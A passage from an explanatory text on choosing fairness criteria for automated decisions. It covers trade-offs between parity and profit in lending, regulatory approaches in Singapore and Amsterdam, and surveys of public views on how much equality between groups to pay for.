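In 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In it, Robert Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers had to deal with them explicitly. Petersen and Novick proposed treating fairness as a problem of maximising expected utility, and counted equal opportunity and reducing disadvantage as large social benefits.

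John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions to rival ethical positions in the same year. An unqualified individualist wants the best available prediction for each applicant, even if that means using race. A qualified individualist also wants to select the best applicants but refuses to use race. A supporter of quotas wants each group to have a fair share of the places. Stating a value for k helps the supporter of quotas argue about how large that share should be, but it doesn't help the qualified individualist, who objects to having a k at all. It still clarifies the disagreement, because each side can see whether the other wants a different k or none.

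According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of fair testing then almost stopped. They attribute this partly to a lack of clear guidance on how to choose among competing definitions, and partly to researchers losing touch with the practical needs of politics and law. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because nobody had found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair.

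Test designers instead began checking whether people of equal ability in different groups were equally likely to answer each question correctly. They often used the rest of the test to measure ability. This check became a standard tool, and it may have lasted because it let experts look for faulty questions without deciding how much performance an employer should give up for a smaller gap between groups.

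Machine-learning researchers rediscovered much of the earlier work. Cole's 1973 rule is the equal opportunity criterion that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, and Darlington's proofs are precedents for the later proofs that fairness criteria conflict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' "cost of fairness" resembles Petersen and Novick's approach. Hutchinson and Mitchell urge machine-learning researchers to take up Linn's advice too, and to connect their criteria openly to ethical positions.

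### Six questions in order

The framework by Hertweck and colleagues is one attempt to make the choice explicit. It consists of six questions, which they illustrate with a bank and a standard set of German credit records.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| What is each decision worth to the decision maker? | 10% interest if the borrower repays, and the loss of the whole loan if not |
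| What is it worth to the decision subjects? | +10 for a loan repaid, −5 for a default, −1 for refusing someone who would repay, 0 for refusing someone who would default |
| Which groups matter? | Women and men |
| Who has an equal claim to benefit? | Everyone who would repay |
| What pattern should the benefits follow? | The worse-off group should do as well as possible |
| How much should the decision maker give up for fairness? | The bank and applicants' representatives choose a point on the Pareto frontier |

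For the third question, Hertweck and colleagues recommend considering only groups whose membership plausibly affects the decision or the outcome. This makes it harder for a firm to pick groups that happen to have similar rates. For the fifth, they list four patterns: make the groups equal, help the worse-off group as much as possible, give extra weight to the worse off, or bring every group up to a minimum. Wilms and Heitz showed that some fairness scores favour people less likely to succeed, so a team should check the cut-offs as well as the scores.

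Demographic parity follows from judging that selection is the benefit, that everyone has an equal claim to it, and that the groups should be equal. A team that disagrees with any of these judgments should use a different criterion, and it is better to find that out before setting a parity target.

The answers can also interact in ways that are easy to miss. The applicants' representatives agreed that a default does a borrower 5 units of harm. But they also decided that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit, which removed defaulters, and therefore that harm, from the calculation. If 80% of the women who would repay get a loan, the women's score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, however many other women default. The fairest rule by this measure lends to everyone who would repay, even if the bank must lend to every future defaulter to reach them.

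The omission may not matter much with these weights, because a loan benefits anyone with a better than 31% chance of repaying. But the weights that Liu and colleagues used for credit scores would raise that threshold to 67%, and leaving out defaulters would then hide a lot of harm. Counting that harm requires including all applicants in the fourth answer.

The bank and the applicants' representatives each have a stake in the result, so a third party might judge fairness better. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) gives this role to a regulator or social planner, who evaluates how benefits are spread across groups and whose utility is separate from those of decision makers and decision subjects.

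### Choosing a point on the frontier

Hertweck and colleagues tested 40,804 combinations of a bank's cut-offs for women and men and kept those on the frontier between profit and fairness. Most of the combinations on the frontier would lose the bank money, so it would not consider them. Among the profitable ones, Hertweck and colleagues suggest that both sides might like three neighbouring points with high fairness scores. Moving from these points towards higher profit would earn the bank only a little more and greatly reduce fairness.

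They say the framework has "no principled solution" to this last choice, which depends on how much the people deciding care about fairness and how much they dislike losing utility. The framework makes those people discuss the sacrifice and stops them from choosing a rule that is worse than another on both fairness and utility. *The need for transparent demographic group trade-offs* also recommends making this choice openly. It warns that loosening a strict equality rule without looking at the results can make a model less accurate without helping any group.

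Looking for a bend in the frontier works only if there is one. In the worked lending example, the cost rises smoothly, so the frontier has no obvious stopping point. In that case, it is more useful to list several options and ask, for each, whether the next step toward parity is worth its cost.

| Gap left, in points | Total cost | Price of narrowing it further, per point | Group a applicants who lose loans | Group b applicants who gain loans |
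|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | none | close to $0 | none | none |
| 9.5 | $2,000 | $1,300 | 70 | 80 |
| 6.25 | $8,700 | $2,800 | 140 | 170 |
| 3 | $20,100 | $4,200 | 210 | 260 |
| 0 | $34,700 | $5,600 | 280 | 350 |

The price can also be stated per applicant. With a gap of 6.25 points, the last applicant approved in group b costs the lender $56 on average, and the last one refused in group a would have earned it $56. A committee may find it easier to say whether changing the decision for one more applicant is worth $56 than to put a value on a percentage point of the gap.

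### What to write down

Once the committee has chosen, it should keep a short record that someone outside the committee could follow. The lender's record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for narrowing the gap | Evidence that group b's recorded repayment rate is partly too low |
| Point chosen | Approve 47.2% of group a and 41.0% of group b, for a gap of 6.25 points |
| Points rejected | No enforcement, because the first steps cost almost nothing; full parity, because it would cost another $26,000 and refuse 140 more people in group a |
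| Implied exchange rate | $2,800 per percentage point, or $56 per changed decision |
| Who decided | The credit committee, with names, date and any dissent |
| Review | In twelve months, or sooner if the audit of repayment records finishes |

The reason belongs in the record because it determines what would change the committee's mind. If the audit found that group b's records were accurate, this lender would have to find another justification or stop enforcing parity. A lender that wanted parity as compensation could keep enforcing it whatever the audit found.

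The committee should also say whether it means to keep the gap or the price constant, since the two policies give different results when conditions change. Suppose the gain on a good loan falls from $1,000 to $600 and the loss on a default rises to $1,400. The unconstrained gap is then 17.5 points. If the lender keeps its gap at 6.25 points, the cost rises from $8,700 to about $28,000, or from 0.5% of its profit to 5.5%. If it keeps its price at $2,800 per point, the cost stays at $8,700 but the gap grows to 11.25 points. Either policy is defensible, but staff who have only the original cut-offs cannot tell which one the committee intended.

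### Singapore's questions for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, published principles in 2018 for financial firms that use artificial intelligence and data analysis. Under one of them, a firm's automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage any group unless the firm can justify it. In January 2021 Veritas, a consortium the authority had set up, published a method for checking a system against the fairness principles.

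A firm using the method examines its system's aims and data, the disadvantage the system causes, its use of personal attributes and the plans for monitoring it. The firm must estimate how well the system meets its fairness aims and how uncertain that estimate is. It then describes the trade-offs it could have made between its fairness and commercial aims, and explains why it prefers the result it chose. This description and explanation are similar to the entries for the chosen and rejected points in the lender's record.

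The consortium tried the method on credit scoring and customer marketing, and the authority later released free software to help firms apply it. The method does not set a fairness measure or a maximum gap, so a bank could follow it carefully and still give up almost no profit for parity. Firms also don't have to publish their answers, so the method is better at making a bank's own staff face the choice than at letting the public judge it.

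### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. The city gave the news organisation Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* unusual access to the project, and they described it in 2025.

The city wanted the model to find problem applications better than its caseworkers did, without discriminating. Developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, which measures error rates, not demographic parity. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers then gave some training records more weight, which largely removed the difference in tests.

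In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding problems, and the city ended the project.

The explicit fairness target was still useful, even though the developers met it in testing and missed it in practice. Because the city had stated what the model was for and kept measuring after the launch, it could see that the model had failed at both fairness and its stated purpose. A city that had only reported the corrected test results might still be using it. The case is a good argument for including a review date in the record and deciding in advance what result would end the project.

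### Will a stated weight invite lawsuits?

In the United States, recording the choice may create legal risk. An employer that wrote down a special value for hiring members of one racial group, as Darlington proposed, would give rejected applicants from other groups evidence of intentional discrimination. Since 1991, it also could not lawfully use that value to set separate cut-offs. A list of rejected options can also help the opposing side in a lawsuit. If a lender recorded that it could have halved its gap for $8,700 and declined, a court might treat that option as a less discriminatory alternative.

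Secrecy has its own risks. The US Employment Service introduced its separate rankings for racial groups without public debate, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, and Congress banned them ten years later. Avoiding debate did not prevent the ban, though an open debate might have ended the practice sooner. Even if a firm keeps no formal record, its emails and code can show a court what it intended.

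The objection is strong against stating a value for each race or sex in American hiring, but weaker against comparing several tests or models and recording why the firm chose one. In Europe, a judge may weigh a rule's harm to a group against its importance to the employer, so a record of the firm's comparison is close to what it needs for its defence. A firm should get legal advice before it makes the comparison, and may have good reason not to publish the results.

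### Is the number more precise than the judgement behind it?

The exchange rate of $2,800 per point is an estimate of what the lender has agreed to pay for parity. It does not measure what parity is worth. The rate would be about $2,300 if there were 20% more applicants near the cut-offs than the lender thinks, and about $3,500 if there were 20% fewer. The record should give that range.

The committee often doesn't need a precise weight to decide. In the college example, any k between 0.3 and 0.6 leads to the same six admissions, so people who favour 0.35 and 0.55 don't need to settle their disagreement. When a small change in the weight would change the decision, the committee should know that the choice is close, and leaving out the number would hide this.

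### Can the procedure disguise a decision already taken?

A manager who wants to keep the current gap can make the existing rule look like a reasonable compromise by choosing groups with similar rates, overstating the cost of defaults or leaving the cheapest options off the list. Hu and Chen's result about welfare weights makes this problem worse, because almost any decision will look best under some set of weights on individuals. The federal vaccine planners described earlier may not have intended to skew the comparison, but they removed the difference in deaths from it by giving three options the same mark for science.

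A few precautions make it harder to work backwards from a preferred result. The committee can answer the first five questions, and date the answers, before anyone calculates the frontier. It can ask someone who does not report to the manager to recalculate the options from the same data. It can also require an explanation for any later change to those answers, because a change made after people have seen the results is the most likely sign of working backwards. A determined manager could still try several versions in private and submit only the last one. But the manager would then have to defend specific numbers to people who can check them, which is harder than defending a general assurance that the firm has balanced fairness against its other goals.

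## Whose values should decide how much parity to enforce?

A committee that writes down an exchange rate between parity and other goals can base it on its members' own values or on another source, such as the public's values. Some researchers have asked the public. Most people want some equality between groups, but how much they want depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

### Rides to court in Santa Clara County

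The public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, represents tens of thousands of people a year who cannot afford a lawyer. If a client misses a court date, the judge often issues a warrant, which can lead to weeks or months in jail. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical programme that would pay for some clients' rides to court.

They used records of 65,193 court dates to estimate each client's chance of turning up without help. They assumed that everyone who got a ride would attend and that rides cost $5 a mile in each direction. To get as many people to court as possible, the office would rank clients by

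(chance of attending with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride

and pay for rides from the top of the list until the money ran out. Take two clients who each have a 60% chance of attending unaided. If one lives two miles away, a $20 ride adds 40 percentage points, or 2 points per dollar. If the other lives eight miles away, the ride costs $80 and adds only half a point per dollar.

The county's Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than its white clients. With $50,000 a year, the office would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. In an earlier version of the study, which used older records and a budget of about $80,000, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference, with averages of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

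To narrow the difference, they subtract a penalty whenever average spending on a group differs from the overall average. This is the lender's penalty, λ, applied to spending instead of selection rates. They tested it in a simulation with 1,000 clients and an average budget of $5 each, in which a program gradually learned who benefited from help. One version of the program spent $3.36 less than the average on each Vietnamese client without the penalty, and $2.21 less with a mild penalty.

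They propose inferring λ from people's choices, so that nobody has to name a number. Suppose plan A gets 900 extra people to court with a spending gap of $4 per client, plan B gets 880 with a gap of $2, and plan C gets 820 with no gap. An official who prefers B to A must think that narrowing the gap by a dollar is worth at least 10 court appearances. If the same official prefers B to C, narrowing the gap by a dollar is worth at most 30. Further comparisons would narrow the range.

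They then surveyed 297 Americans, a sample that resembled US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read about an invented place with equal numbers of Black and white clients, where Black clients lived farther from court. They then chose one of five spending plans. The vast majority chose a plan that gave up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both favoured roughly equal spending on average, but people within each party disagreed widely.

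This is good evidence that most people give equality some weight, but weaker evidence about how much. Equal spending was the middle plan of the five, and people who are unsure often pick the middle. The choice of measure also matters, because the average answer in both surveys was close to equality on whichever measure respondents saw. The 2024 survey was about spending, while the 2021 survey, of 136 people, was about each group's share of the rides.

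Spending the same amount on each group does not produce demographic parity when rides cost more for one group. If a ride costs $20 for a white client and $40 for a Black client, spending $25,000 on each group buys 1,250 rides for white clients and 625 for Black clients. Under demographic parity, the same $50,000 would buy about 833 rides for each group, with two thirds of the money going to Black clients.

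### Advertising food assistance

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues asked a similar question about a real budget in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023). The non-profit Code for America runs GetCalFresh, a website that helps Californians apply for food assistance. It finds applicants partly through Google ads, and spends about $400 a day on them in San Diego County. About 23% of adults living in poverty there mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers made up about 7% of the applicants the ads brought in.

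In a two-week trial in 2020, an application from the Spanish-language campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one from the English-language campaign. A different way of bidding for ads reduced the ratio to 1.4. The table shows what the same daily budget could achieve under the more expensive bidding method. The third row is interpolated to the point where Spanish speakers' share of applicants matches their share of people in poverty.

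| Budget for Spanish ads | English speakers applying per day | Spanish speakers applying per day | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Parity therefore means about a fifth fewer applicants.

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans, of whom 1,532 passed checks on attention and understanding. Each respondent saw six ways of dividing one budget and chose the better of the two in every possible pair, making 15 choices in all. Some saw trade-offs based on the real ads, and others saw invented trade-offs.

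In one realistic version, reaching a Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching three English speakers. After adjustment to match the US population, 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans preferred the plan with the most applicants. In the other, reaching a Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching six English speakers, and the figures were 27% and 48%. Everyone else preferred fewer applicants with more Spanish speakers among them. GetCalFresh has since moved its ad spending roughly to the 23% benchmark.

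Doubling the sacrifice hardly changed the answers. With about 150 people from each party in each version, the survey could have missed a modest effect. But if respondents were weighing applicants against equality, the larger sacrifice would probably have put more of them off. They may have been endorsing a principle, encouraged by the 23% figure the researchers had given them.

### When people put accuracy first

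Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, got a seemingly opposite result. They asked 777 Americans about automated systems for prison sentencing, health insurance, mortgages and hiring. Those who had to choose between accuracy and avoiding bias mostly chose accuracy: 80% for prison, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring.

But the system in question was biased in favour of brunettes, and the only option without any bias gave "highly incorrect" results. Few people think that blondes have suffered an injustice that a lender should put right, whereas Spanish speakers face known obstacles in applying for food assistance. The two results are consistent if people care about a gap partly because of who is behind and why, as most of the moral arguments for parity also imply.

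Bosri and colleagues found that priorities changed with the setting too. The same participants chose between avoiding bias and stopping employees from finding out whose sensitive records had trained the system. Avoiding bias came first for 76% of them in hiring but only 40% in mortgages. A weight people give in one setting may therefore be wrong for another.

### One Spanish speaker or six English speakers?

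Koenecke and colleagues also asked respondents directly whether they would rather help one Spanish-speaking applicant or several English-speaking ones. This time, most people in both parties chose the English speakers.

Different ratios may explain part of the reversal. In the more expensive version, the direct question offered six English speakers for one Spanish speaker, while the plans in the table exchange about three for one. The ratios can't explain all of it, because respondents who saw the cheaper version also chose the English speakers when offered three for one.

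The researchers think the plans are the better guide, because an agency chooses between plans, not individuals. They add that anyone who valued each Spanish speaker at a fixed number of English speakers would always pick one of the extreme plans, whereas many respondents picked one in between. This suggests that people care about the overall balance, but it doesn't show that the direct question misled them. Each additional Spanish-speaking applicant does mean about three fewer English-speaking ones, and a plan may be easier to approve of because those people are out of sight.

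Someone could consistently support the plan and reject the swap. For instance, they might want swaps only while Spanish speakers are under-represented, a condition the direct question didn't mention. Others may not have noticed the tension between their answers. A researcher who wants a usable exchange rate should show people both answers and ask which one they would keep.

### Turning answers into weights

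The simplest way to get weights is to ask a policy maker to score each goal. In *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020) warn that people often give different scores when asked a second time. They prefer to have the policy maker compare goals two at a time on a scale from one to nine. Suppose profit is twice as important as parity, and parity is three times as important as equal error rates. Profit should then be six times as important as equal error rates, which gives weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the policy maker instead says profit is only twice as important as equal error rates, the calculation reveals the inconsistency.

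*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets several stakeholders negotiate weights for accuracy and eight measures of fairness. One measure compares groups' average predictions without adjusting for merit, which is close to demographic parity. Others compare only people with similar qualifications, so stakeholders who disagree about whether group differences are legitimate can each find a measure that fits their view.

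Both methods share a weakness. "Profit is twice as important as parity" has no clear meaning until someone says how much profit and how much parity. In the lending example, full parity cost 1.9% of profit with one break-even point and 44% with another, and few people would want the same weights for both. Stakeholders should see the decisions their weights produce, then have a chance to change the weights.

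A survey in Mexico, described in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), asked people to divide money between households instead of choosing abstract weights. The households differed in one respect, such as income or whether they were indigenous, and the survey varied the exchange rate between them. Someone who would rather give 100 pesos to an indigenous household than 150 to another, but switches when the other would get 200, values a peso to the indigenous household at between 1.5 and 2 pesos to the other. This method also shows whether people respond to the exchange rate at all.

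People who can't say how much they would give up for parity may still know what they would find unacceptable. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes workshops for the lending platform Kiva in which participants discussed which measurements would show the highest level of fairness to a particular stakeholder, a middling level and a failure.

### Who has the right to decide?

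None of this shows how much parity is right, because a majority might accept a large gap out of dislike for the group it disadvantages. The surveys on inequality in health have the same limitation. Knowing the right amount wouldn't settle who should decide it either, since a legislature can have the authority to set a speed limit and still set it too high.

A firm's managers know its costs best and can correct a mistake quickly. They also answer to the owners, whose money pays for parity. But the firm keeps whatever it saves by leaving a gap between groups, so its managers are poor judges of how much its profit should count against parity. They are better placed to decide how to reach a parity target than to set one.

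The people affected have the most at stake, and they know things that outsiders miss. They might also reject the choice they are offered. Respondents in the Santa Clara survey could only decide how to divide up rides. A client might well have first suggested that judges not issue warrants when clients miss court, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say could reduce jail time more simply.

The people affected by a decision want different things. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a bail decision, defendants want to avoid wrongful detention, while a judge worries about releasing someone who will commit a crime. Future victims also have a stake, but nobody knows who they are. Consulting everyone affected therefore exposes the conflict without resolving it. In some cases the conflict may matter less than expected. In the food assistance survey, people who had received the benefit, and Hispanic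 respondents who spoke Spanish, answered much like everyone else. But the survey was in English, so it probably missed many of the people the ads were failing to reach.

The public pays for public programmes, and most people have no personal stake in how an agency divides up rides to court. This makes them fairly impartial, but it also gives them little reason to think hard about the question, which may be why the wording affects their answers so much.

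Legislators can hear evidence from all sides and impose the same duty on every firm in a market, and voters can remove them from office. But their rules are necessarily crude. A fixed maximum gap might cost one lender almost nothing and put another out of business. Legislators also leave hard questions open, as Congress did when it failed to define "business necessity".

Judges have to give reasons and hear even a single complainant, however unpopular the complaint. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the US Supreme Court suggested that courts should look more closely at laws that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may not protect them. But judges see only the disputes people bring, usually after the harm, and they have no special knowledge of how many court appearances a smaller gap is worth.

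It seems best for legislators to set limits that apply to everyone, for courts to enforce them, and for each organisation to decide how much parity to enforce within those limits, together with people from each affected group. Zhang and colleagues' method is similar in that it discards every rule that fails the four-fifths test before applying anyone's weights. Where no law sets a limit, a company's managers will decide by default. They then have a duty to consult, but no special insight into what parity is worth.

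### Can a majority set the price for a minority?

In the flood, each drone flight saves five people in the city or one in the suburbs. Suppose 1,100 people are stranded in the suburbs and 900 in the city, and everyone votes for their own survival. The suburbs win, and the 100 available flights save 100 people instead of 500. If the numbers were reversed, the city would win and nobody in the suburbs would be saved. The result depends only on where more people happen to live, so the losers have no reason to think anyone has weighed their claims.

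A majority that bears the consequences itself has a better claim to decide. Taxpayers who vote to compensate a lender for closing its gap are spending their own money. In the Santa Clara survey, by contrast, respondents were dividing a benefit that few of them would ever need, and a mistake would mean time in jail for somebody else.

One test is whether the majority would accept the same trade-off if it were on the losing side. Some of the invented trade-offs in the food assistance survey come close to this test because they made English speakers the expensive group. Even then, Republicans were more likely than other respondents to favour the plan with the most English speakers, although most Republicans did not favour it. The researchers conclude that some of the apparent support for efficiency in the realistic versions was a preference for English speakers. An official who uses such a survey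 should try to exclude that preference, for the same reason that a restaurant should ignore its customers' wish not to sit near Black diners.

A majority decision can pass this test and still be unacceptable. People who could lose their liberty or lives should also be able to challenge the rule before someone who doesn't depend on the majority's votes.

### Does the average opinion give a defensible number?

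Suppose a lender with the 12.5-point gap from the worked example asks five people how much it should be willing to pay to narrow the gap by one point.

| Price per point | Gap this person would leave, in points |
|---|---|
| $0 | 12.5 |
| $0 | 12.5 |
| $2,000 | 8.0 |
| $4,000 | 3.5 |
| $30,000 | 0 |

The same five opinions could give the lender full parity or less than half of it, depending on how the lender combines them. The average price, $7,200, is enough to close the gap. The median price, $2,000, leaves a gap of 8 points. Averaging the gaps instead of the prices leaves 7.3 points.

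The median is the best of these for most purposes. One person with an extreme view can't control it, and the fifth person would gain nothing by saying $300,000. But it doesn't account for how much each person has at stake, so it suits groups whose members would be affected about equally.

Averaging works well for factual guesses, such as the weight of an ox, because people's errors tend to cancel out. There is no similar reason to expect an average of moral views to be close to the truth. If half of a committee wants every drone to go to the city and the other half wants equal chances, the average is about 58 flights to the city and 42 to the suburbs, which nobody on the committee thinks is right. The members might still accept that split as a fair way to settle a dispute between equals, which is a respectable reason to use it.

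An organisation that relies on a median should also publish the spread of answers. If all five people had said about $2,000, the lender could adopt that price with some confidence. But because the answers range from $0 to $30,000, it should expect people to challenge the decision and be ready to reopen it.
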